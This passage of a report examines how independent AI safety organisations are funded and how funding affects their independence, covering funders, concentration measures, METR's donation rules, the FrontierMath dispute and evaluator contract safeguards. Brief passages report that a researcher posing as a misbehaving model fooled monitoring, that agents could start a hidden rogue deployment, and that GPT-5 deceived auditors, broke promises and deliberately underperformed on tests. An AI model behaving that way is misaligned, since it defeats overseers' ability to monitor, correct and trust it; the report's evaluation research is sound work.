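# Long-term funding for independent AI safety research organisations

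## What independent AI safety organisations do, and who pays for them now

Independent AI safety organisations study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence from outside the companies that build it. They test AI systems for dangerous abilities, look for ways to keep such systems under human control, and advise governments on policy. Most of these systems come from a handful of frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general AI models.

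Most of this outside work has no paying customer. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, most organisations on the charity's job board rely largely on grants. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. In 2025, Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $400 million.

### Three kinds of organisation

A third-party evaluator tests a company's models or reviews its safety claims. One such evaluator, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, on whether AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could cause harm inside the companies that make them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies use them. METR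 examined what the agents could do, whether they would try anything harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from a company that was actively looking.

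Technical research institutes work on the underlying science and don't have to test any particular company's product. Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, studies alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. It plans to use AI models to speed up both the theory and the experiments.

GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a policy institute. Its researchers publish on topics from the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism to the cost of data centres, and one served as a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. GovAI also trains fellows (81 in 2025) and advises AI companies on their safety policies. The three types of organisation overlap. FAR.AI, a technical institute, is adding a governance team, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, builds tests that both evaluators and companies use.

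### What the money buys

Independent AI safety organisations spend most of their money on staff. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts its spending for the year at $11.9 million, almost double that of 2024. About 60% went on staff, including fellows. Another 20% went on premises and equipment, partly to fit out a new London office, and the last 20% covered contractors, events and travel. GovAI ended the year with 40 full-time staff, so it spent roughly $300,000 per post in total. Forethought, a smaller research group, plans to spend a similar amount per post. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a baseline budget for 2026 of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time posts.

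Independent safety organisations pay high salaries because AI companies want the same people. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, says that companies' arguments for the safety of their models increasingly depend on details of how the models were trained. To judge such arguments, METR needs staff who might otherwise work at those companies, and fundraising is one of the limits on its hiring. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving, a funder, writes in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that safety staff at big AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year. LawAI (2026), a policy institute, cites reports that Meta offered a single researcher €190 million. That is more than the annual budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the European AI Office or the UK AI Security Institute, which are public bodies that oversee the industry. The US center has about $10 million a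 year. The Meta offer is an extreme case and says little about ordinary pay, but it shows how much AI companies can spend on hiring.

Computing power is the other big cost, at least for technical work. Researchers pay for the chips that run experiments and for tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for the use of their models. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the institute needs. Resolution pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, though it won't match the shares that frontier companies give their staff. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking encourages grantees to consider bigger budgets for computing and pay, and reports a recommendation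 of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, another technical institute.

### Core funding, project grants and in-kind support

The terms of a grant matter as well as its size. An organisation may spend core funding on any part of its work, while a project grant pays for one named piece of work. In-kind support is goods or services, such as free access to a model or computing credits.

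Epoch AI's *Funders* lists both general support and grants for specific projects. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $22.7 million in general support. It had already given $2.7 million in March for a public tracker of data centres, $600,000 in July for computing and, a year earlier, $70,000 to improve a mathematics test. Epoch can move the general support, but not the tracker money, to a new question if the old one is no longer useful.

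Some funders mainly pay for specific projects. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an AI Safety Fund that asked for proposals on set topics and shared more than $5 million among 11 grantees. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists each grantee and its project. Apollo Research, for instance, received money to build monitors that watch AI agents for signs of scheming.

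METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but they support it in kind with what it calls "significant free tokens", which it uses for research as well as evaluations. Barnes names free model access as one of METR's conflicting incentives. The incentive is real because a company can stop providing the tokens, and an evaluator that had to buy all of its tokens would spend more.

### Independence and stability

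Almost every organisation in the field describes itself as independent, and the word covers at least two different things. *Analytic independence* is the freedom to choose questions, methods and conclusions, and to publish them, without a funder's consent. An organisation may have some of these freedoms and lack others:

- **Question.** A general grant leaves the choice of topic with the researchers. A call for proposals on set topics moves much of that choice to the funder, even if the funder never looks at the work again.
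- **Method.** The researchers decide which tests to run, on what evidence, and when the evidence is good enough.
- **Conclusion.** Nobody who pays can change the finding. IST's *Intellectual Independence Policy*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has a rule of this sort: the institute, and not the donor or partner, controls the work that comes out of a sponsored project.
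- **Publication.** The organisation can release its findings, including the unwelcome ones.

METR was free to draw its own conclusions in its risk report, but less free to show the public the evidence behind them. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* gives the terms in METR's own words: the four companies had no editorial control, but could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed. Epoch sometimes accepts a similar limit. It asks for full editorial independence over anything it can publish, but acknowledges that some of its advice to governments on sensitive topics stays private.

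*Perceived independence* is how far outsiders believe that an organisation has analytic independence. An organisation can have either without the other. Epoch has done paid work for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do. Even if Epoch kept complete control of every result, a sceptical reader who saw its client list could still discount the findings, and could not tell from the findings alone whether Epoch had that control.

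An institute could take no company money and still let its only charitable donor veto reports in private, so that it looked independent without being so. Funders also influence institutes in milder ways, and openly. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) takes no funding from for-profit organisations and lists intellectual independence as a core value. 80,000 Hours recounts how a grantmaker then at Coefficient Giving suggested that IAPS branch out from research and start a fellowship. IAPS had already considered the idea, and the advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead. The fellowship may well have been a good idea, and no research finding was at stake, but a funder helped decide what the institute does, and readers would not guess that from its funding statement.

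Stability, here meaning the ability to keep staff and research plans when one funder leaves, is separate from the freedoms listed above. Resolution may have all of those freedoms, but Coefficient Giving is its only initial funder, and if Coefficient Giving left, the institute would have to find another funder or shrink. It hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources later. FAR.AI names five principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) and argues that diversified funding helps it cope with changes. However, the number of funders is weak evidence of stability without the size of each one's share, and one of the five, the AI Safety Fund, now appears to be winding down.

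### Who pays in 2025 and 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) tallies the main philanthropic funders as of 1 November 2026. Manifund is a donation platform and includes itself in the list.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 ($m) | Expected 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, formerly Open Philanthropy; main donors Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
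| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, with some funds of its own | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | British nonprofit that pools money from over a dozen donors | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
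| Lightcone Commons | Grant platform for several donors, new in 2026 | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes small grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Grant programme of the German investor Jan Beckers | not given | 10 |
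| Manifund | Open platform for donors and projects | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |

These figures are estimates, often best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, which makes its own grants. Manifund thinks the overlaps don't change the overall picture, which seems right for the large rows.

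The figures in the 2026 column are less certain than those in the 2025 column. As of November, the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it described in June as nearly final. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's "up to $100m" covers all its causes, including animal welfare. Even Coefficient Giving had trouble predicting its own giving. In March its chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, but by September it was on track to commit over $1 billion, including $352 million in August alone.

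The table also leaves out governments and companies. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched a research fund called the Alignment Project, which has £27 million from governments, companies and donors, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The chip maker Nvidia has promised computing that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. This in-kind contribution is as large as any figure in the table except Coefficient Giving's.

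### How concentrated the funding is

Funding concentration is the degree to which money comes from few sources. One simple measure is the "effective number of funders", which is one divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the total. Four equal funders have shares of 0.25 each, so the squares add up to 0.25 and the effective number is 4. When one funder gives far more than the rest, the number falls towards 1.

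The listed sums for 2025 add up to $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving gave 72% and seven other funders gave the rest. Squaring each funder's share and adding the results gives 0.541, with 0.522 from Coefficient Giving and 0.019 from all the others together. One divided by 0.541 is about 1.85, compared with 2 if two donors had each given half, so funding was slightly more concentrated than it would have been with two equal donors.

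For 2026 the total is $1,852 million and Coefficient Giving's share drops to 54%. The squared shares add up to 0.330, which gives an effective number of about 3.0 funders. A good part of this improvement on 2025 depends on the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million, without which the number is 2.4. Moskovitz is one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, and counting the $29 million he is putting into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round with Coefficient Giving's money would lower the number from 3.0 to 2.9. The 2025 figure is less sensitive to how the money is counted. Replacing Manifund's $409 million for Coefficient Giving's AI safety giving that year with the funder's own, narrower count of $351 million only raises the result to 2.0.

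A single organisation's funding can be far more concentrated than the field's. Coefficient Giving gave about 96% of the total across donations since 2022 for which Epoch AI lists an amount, so Epoch's effective number of funders is 1.1. These figures exclude Epoch's income from paid work. People in the field disagree about how much influence this gives Coefficient Giving. The measure also treats funders' fortunes as unconnected, but Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's both depend heavily on the value of AI companies.

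### Six answers to "who should pay?"

Some people think safety organisations should refuse money from AI companies and their employees. Others would accept company money if written safeguards protect the work. Many organisations rely on large philanthropic grants, which some people defend as the best option available. Others want public funding, from taxes or a compulsory levy on AI companies. Another proposal is a pooled fund, with one body distributing money from governments, companies and donors. The last proposal is to give organisations an endowment, capital whose returns would fund their work indefinitely.

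## Refusing money from AI companies and their staff

A company that pays for one evaluation can decide not to pay for the next, so an evaluator that depends on these fees risks losing income if it upsets a client. Its staff know this when they choose tests and word conclusions. People who want evaluators to refuse company money think an evaluator should lose nothing by judging a company harshly. This view doesn't assume that anyone is corrupt. Even if fees rarely changed a finding, readers couldn't tell which findings they had changed.

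In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. METR had no fee to lose by publishing this. A paid evaluator might have written the same thing, so the case doesn't prove that refusing fees made a difference.

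Anthropic accepts much of the principle. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. It added that pooled or government funding would be better, as *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported.

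The other argument for refusal is that outsiders can check a simple rule more easily than a promise of good conduct. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and the industry behind it, has refused corporate donations since it became independent in mid-2022. It relies on foundation grants, which generally aren't tied to specific projects, and says that it lets no funder dictate its topics or findings. Readers can check the ban on corporate donations against AI Now's list of supporters, but they have to take its word about funders' influence.

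AI Now's ban covers all corporations, while METR's covers only AI companies. Unlike AI Now's funding statement, METR's rule mentions gifts from companies' employees.

### How METR's rule became stricter

METR used to accept some gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. In a fundraising post, Barnes wrote that METR took no payment from the companies for evaluations but was open to donations from individual employees, within limits. For example, it excluded senior decision-makers, and employees' gifts had to make up less than half of its funding.

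By late 2026 METR had dropped this exception. METR states on its donation page, *Why donate?*, that it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" matter because wealthy people often give through donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a charity, which legally makes the gift but normally follows the donor's advice. A rule that covered only gifts "by" employees would still allow these donations.

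The old limits allowed employees of AI companies to provide a large share of METR's funding. In its *Progress Report* (November 2025), METR said that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. On a budget of $15 million, these employees could have given almost $7.5 million, which METR could hardly have lost without cutting staff. The real share may have been far smaller, but outsiders had to trust METR's calculations and its judgement of who counted as senior. Under the present rule, any gift from an employee is a breach.

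Outsiders still can't fully check whether METR follows the rule, because it names more than a dozen supporters and then thanks "many others". It also recommends giving through every.org, which passes donations on in batches, so METR probably relies in part on donors to say where they work.

A funding rule can't address the ties that staff have, and METR has a separate conflict of interest policy for those. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments. Staff write down the potential conflicts of everyone who worked on an assessment and what each person did, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment" (quoted in Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*).

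Bak-Coleman doubts that METR and similar organisations pass. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. This is a fair criticism of METR's independence, but it would apply equally if METR had no donors.

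### Which money counts as company money

Money from AI companies reaches charities by many routes, so a rule against accepting it has to specify which routes it covers. Two questions follow from the argument for refusal: whether the company could stop the gift, and whether the donor would lose money if a harsh report hurt the company. The table applies both questions to five cases and shows how METR's rule, as worded, treats each one.

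| Source of the gift | Could the company stop it? | Does the donor lose if the company does? | METR's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's budget | Yes | Yes | Forbids it |
| An employee's salary | Not after payday | Slightly | Forbids it |
| An employee's shares | Not once the employee owns them | Yes | Forbids it |
| Shares that a departed founder has sold | No | No | Seems to allow it |
| A foundation that owns part of the company | Yes, if they share directors | Yes | Unclear |

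The ban on gifts from salaries is the hardest to justify when donors are considered individually, because a junior engineer who gives $1,000 has no real influence over an evaluator. The better reasons for it are that many small gifts add up and that a rule without exceptions is easier to check. Some employers also match their staff's donations, so a gift from salary can bring in company money.

Shares are a bigger problem, because a damaging report could lower their price. An employee who plans to give away shares over several years has a reason to prefer mild reports. If the evaluator keeps the shares, it also becomes a part-owner of the company it judges. It can avoid this by selling them immediately, but the donor's remaining shares could still lose value.

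A founder who instead leaves the company, sells every share and donates the cash has no shares left for a harsh report to devalue. Bak-Coleman is not persuaded by such sales, or by transfers of shares to charitable vehicles. He asks how people would feel about evaluators of BP and Shell whose money came from a charity built on oil wealth. He is concerned about the whole structure, in which the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

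That objection is strong as a point about perceived independence, since many readers would probably react as Bak-Coleman expects, but much weaker as a claim about incentives. The founder may still have friends at the company and a reputation tied to it, but a former employee who gives nothing may have the same ties.

Refusing money based on its original source would also rule out much of the field's funding. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. SE Gyges notes that METR also received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. That programme was funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. SE Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR from the start, but admits to having no proof.

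Unlike a founder who has sold their shares, an investor who still holds shares in an AI company loses money if the company does, even if their donations pass through several charities. Each charity does make it harder for the investor to steer the money, or to punish an evaluator by withdrawing it. METR's rule covers employees but not investors, which is probably its largest gap.

### The OpenAI Foundation

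A foundation that owns part of an AI company is the most important of the five cases, because the OpenAI Foundation has so much money. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a restructuring in October 2025 left that nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the company with a 26% stake. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), the Foundation had about $130 billion in assets in January 2026, most of it in that stake.

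If the stake made up nearly all of that sum, a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost the Foundation about $1.3 billion. That is ten times the $130 million in "AI resilience" grants the Foundation was finalising in June. *Resilience in the age of AI*, in which OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba set out the Foundation's plans, lists four areas for these grants: biological threats, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. Safety organisations can therefore expect only part of the money.

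The OpenAI Foundation expects to go well beyond this, investing more than $1 billion across several programmes within a year and $25 billion in AI resilience and medical research "in the years ahead". No law requires it to keep to a schedule. Most large American foundations must pay out 5% of their assets a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so the requirement doesn't apply. If it did, the Foundation would have had to pay out $6.5 billion a year.

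Zaremba says the Foundation's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. He says that AI companies already invest heavily in the safety of their models, but that society also needs independent institutions to evaluate them. So the Foundation hopes to pay for outside evaluators, some of whom would presumably have to evaluate OpenAI.

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company. The exceptions are Zico Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general required a second such director within a year, and Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

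OpenAI presents the link as an advantage. Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, has argued that the nonprofit's stake will be worth more as the company succeeds, and that the nonprofit will spend the gains on its charitable work. This could produce a great deal of money for charity, but it also means that an evaluator with a grant from the Foundation would have a funder with a financial stake in OpenAI's success.

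Some evidence suggests that the Foundation will fund its critics. PICO California, a community organising network, belongs to a coalition that campaigns for more accountability at OpenAI. The Foundation gave it $450,000 for general support, with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual ones for American charities, and PICO plans to stay in the coalition. But in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI also subpoenaed the internal communications of several nonprofits, including members of the same coalition. Neither case involved an evaluator with unfavourable findings about a model, which would be a harder test.

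It is unclear whether METR's rule covers the Foundation, which is legally separate from the company, and a company director isn't necessarily an employee. But the reasons for the rule apply more strongly to the Foundation than to most employees. An evaluator that refused $100 from an OpenAI engineer but accepted $10 million from the OpenAI Foundation would be taking on the larger conflict of interest.

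The OpenAI Foundation would look much more like a founder who has left the company and sold their shares if it had separate directors and sold most of its stake. When nonprofit health insurers in California became for-profit companies in the 1990s, the agreements created charities governed separately from the companies. Critics also point to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls drug companies but, they say, has a fully independent board.

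### What refusal costs

An organisation that refuses money from AI companies and their staff has fewer possible donors, and it turns away some people who earn a lot and care about AI safety. METR says it has found other donors. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR also says independent funding has been crucial to its freedom to pursue the most promising research.

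Donations don't automatically grow with the work, though. If three more companies ask for evaluators, a firm that charges fees can bill all three, while METR has to find more donors. SE Gyges says METR has about 35 staff and thinks that is far too few to check a company with thousands. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes the opposite view from METR on fees, arguing that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in larger and older industries.

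Refusing this money probably also means lower pay for staff. METR offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", according to its *Careers* page, but base salary leaves out the shares that AI companies give their staff, which can be worth far more. METR can still recruit from those companies. The economist Tom Cunningham, who joined in autumn 2025, had most recently worked at OpenAI. Hires like this ease the staff shortage, but they also add to the movement between companies and evaluators that worries Bak-Coleman.

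An evaluator that refuses money still needs access to a company's models and data. METR still uses free tokens, which SE Gyges thinks are worth millions of dollars. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR responds by disclosing the tokens, describing the important redactions, and saying that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

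## Taking company money under written safeguards

Some organisations accept money from AI companies and rely on contracts to protect their work. They think the payer's identity matters less than what the payer can do after signing. For example, a $1 million contract that lets the company veto the report gives it more influence than a $3 million contract without a veto.

Fees have practical advantages too. A contract gives an organisation income it can plan around, and fee income grows with demand. Apollo Research (2026) expected demand for its tests to keep growing and thought it would struggle to meet that demand as a nonprofit. Fees also keep charitable money from paying for a rich company's testing. *We are committed to transparency* gives this as FAR.AI's reason for charging companies market rates where it can, while it offers nonprofits and public bodies discounts or free help.

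Companies also know more about the technology than donors do, and they sometimes pay for work when donors haven't. Epoch AI approached several possible funders for its mathematics test before OpenAI provided money and technical expertise.

### Epoch AI's clients

Epoch AI's website gives the amounts of nearly all donations of $70,000 or more. For paid work, it lists the client, year and subject but not the price, and it may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each appear three times, and xAI and Anthropic once each. Readers can see that Epoch tests models for companies that pay it, but not how much of its income any of those companies provides.

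Before taking on a client, Epoch asks whether the client makes important decisions about AI, whether Epoch will learn from the work, and whether it can publish the results. It uses any profit mainly to subsidise its public research. Epoch also promises to disclose every industry sponsorship and every agreement that gives a company access to data, a promise it first made after a dispute over FrontierMath.

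### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a standard set of difficult mathematics problems for comparing AI models. Epoch wanted to keep the problems secret, so it had the contributing mathematicians sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to send problems by email.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark and owns them. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

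Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. Their contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming it publicly. Epoch asked before the announcement, but OpenAI agreed only in time for the presentation of its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, while other leading models scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). That day, a new version of Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". One reader doubted that this meant funding, and Epoch still hadn't explained that OpenAI had the solutions.

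An Epoch contractor drew attention to this in January 2025 with a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The contractor complained that many contributors hadn't known who was paying and might have declined to help if they had. One commenter estimated from Epoch's job adverts that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. It had told some mathematicians that an AI company was paying, without naming the company, and had told others nothing. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later acknowledged that the contract did allow it to tell every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor, so OpenAI's terms caused only part of the secrecy.

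The secrecy also cast doubt on o3's score. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI could keep that promise and still use the problems to compare experimental models and develop the best ones further, which its rivals couldn't do. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI hadn't seen, which Epoch was still preparing.

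Epoch then set aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose sponsors publicly. It kept OpenAI as a client, and in 2026 OpenAI paid it to audit FrontierMath's data.

Nothing in this case shows that OpenAI's money changed a result. The case does support the view that terms matter. Under a better contract, Epoch could have taken the same money, named OpenAI from the start and kept the solutions to itself, which would have prevented most of the harm. The case also helps explain why organisations accept bad terms. Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder, but it had already looked for other funders and was probably in a weak position to insist on better terms.

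### Apollo Research

Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, meaning they secretly pursue aims their makers didn't intend. It ran evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025, according to *About Apollo*. In September 2026 it spent three days testing a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Apollo began as a project under a nonprofit sponsor and received grants, including $2,178,700 from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its legal form. It has raised money from investors and is building software that monitors AI agents, while donors still pay for some of its research and policy work. One of its three board seats belongs to a director independent of the company and its funders, and that director may put the mission first. Apollo's announcement gives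 no income figures, so we can't tell from it how much Apollo depends on any one client.

Apollo Research charges fees to the companies it evaluates but accepts no grants or investment from them. Its software may create a harder conflict of interest, because Apollo plans to sell it first to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents, which could include companies it evaluates. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators working inside AI companies to have no other significant business with them.

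The auditing firm Arthur Andersen is the classic warning against selling other services to a client you audit. It earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from advising it (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*). An AI evaluator that also sells software to its client could similarly lose both contracts after an unfavourable report.

### What each safeguard prevents, and how it can fail

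A right to publish without the client's consent stops a company from suppressing a report. Confidentiality can still weaken this right, because a report on an unreleased model usually draws on company secrets. FAR.AI has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish, yet confidentiality agreements often prevent it from discussing its tests of unreleased models. A good clause limits the grounds for cuts. For example, under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its next reports, but may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable.

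Companies have good reasons to delay publishing some findings, such as security flaws they haven't fixed yet. A time limit stops them from holding a report until it no longer matters. If Epoch's contract had let it name OpenAI 14 days after asking to, the public would have known about the sponsor weeks before o3's score came out. But a 60-day limit is little use if the company releases its model after 30 days. A limit also doesn't work if the company can restart it with each new draft.

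A rule that an evaluator's fee can't depend on its findings removes any direct reward for favourable ones. Apollo has this rule, and the AI Evaluator Forum asks for it too. But the rule covers only the current contract, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluator may still think future work or continued access depends on pleasing the client.

A ceiling on each client's share of income limits what an evaluator can lose by upsetting one of them. In other industries the threshold is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues think evaluators may need a higher threshold because there are so few frontier AI companies. A ceiling for each client also doesn't limit dependence on the industry as a whole. An evaluator with eight AI companies each paying 10% of its income would get 80% of its income from them. FAR.AI avoids this by capping its combined income from all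 for-profit AI developers at 10%. The cap also covers money from charities acting on the developers' behalf, which might include the OpenAI Foundation.

Public disclosure lets readers judge a conflict of interest for themselves if the disclosure is early and specific. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, and that none came from the companies themselves. It also promises to label any paid evaluation as paid and to make the company do the same. But a reader who knows about the 32% still can't tell whether it affected a report on Anthropic.

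Rules on shareholdings stop staff from losing money when they criticise a company. A complete ban on holding shares in AI companies would exclude many experts, and former employees of private companies can't easily sell theirs at short notice. Brundage and colleagues would forbid direct holdings only for the people who lead an audit, and have everyone else disclose theirs. Such rules can miss shares that staff hold through investment funds, as well as the organisation's own investments. Epoch, for example, puts part of its funds into chip and AI stocks.

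Apollo goes further and withdraws anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Withdrawal works only if the rules cover the conflict and the person discloses it. The AI Evaluator Forum has had a standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, since December 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers. In a small organisation, the person with the conflict may be the only one who can do the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving recent company employees a narrow technical task under someone else's lead.

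### What a year's notice is worth

A client can respect all these safeguards and still leave. Suppose one client pays $3 million of an organisation's $10 million annual income, and cancels after the organisation publishes a damaging result. Without a notice period, the organisation immediately starts losing $250,000 a month. Over a year, that would have paid for ten staff at GovAI's cost of roughly $300,000 per post. With a year's notice, the client has to pay another $3 million while the organisation looks for new income.

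The table shows the total income lost if the organisation replaces the $3 million at a steady pace.

| Time needed to replace the client | Loss without notice | Loss with a year's notice |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $1.5 million | Nothing |
| Two years | $3 million | $0.75 million |
| Never (loss over the first three years) | $9 million | $6 million |

In the two-year case, the organisation has replaced half of the money by the time the client stops paying. The gap then starts at $1.5 million a year and shrinks to zero over the second year, for a total loss of $0.75 million. A 10% ceiling would protect the organisation nearly as well, even without any notice. The client would pay only $1 million a year, so the organisation would lose $1 million over a two-year search for replacement funding.

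The notice clause has to cover contracts that expire as well as those the client cancels. Otherwise, a client with two months left can let the contract expire without giving notice. A client could also keep paying but cut off access to its models, which would prevent the organisation from doing the work.

### Self-censorship

Even if a company must give a year's notice before ending its funding, an organisation may lose income after a harsh report. Its staff may therefore soften a sentence or leave out an uncertain finding before the company sees a draft, without breaking the contract. Critics of company fees often point to credit rating agencies, which are paid by the borrowers they rate.

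Bak-Coleman illustrates the problem with an invented evaluator. During an evaluation, the company he is evaluating offers him a job at four times his salary, and he also worries that it won't invite him back if his report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues share some of this concern. They think evaluators who compete for companies' contracts may favour the client, consciously or not, and they wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models in which evaluators don't depend directly on money from the companies they evaluate.

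Paid evaluators do publish unwelcome findings. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes how OpenAI's model gave false measurements to auditors, broke explicit promises and deliberately did badly on tests to avoid losing abilities. OpenAI kept working with Apollo afterwards. This is limited evidence, because Apollo also found GPT-5 less deceptive than OpenAI's earlier o3, and readers can't tell whether Apollo left anything out of the published report.

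A better reply from defenders of fees is that refusing them removes only one of an evaluator's reasons to censor itself. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce takes no payment for the work, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. An institute that lives on one donor's grants may likewise hesitate to embarrass the donor.

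An evaluator can also make its self-censorship easier to spot by publishing its questions, measures and pass marks before testing, a step Brundage and colleagues suggest. Readers can then see whether the report drops or changes any of them. They can't see the questions the evaluator decided not to ask, but a second evaluator might ask them. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to bring in several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree.

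## Relying on large philanthropic grants

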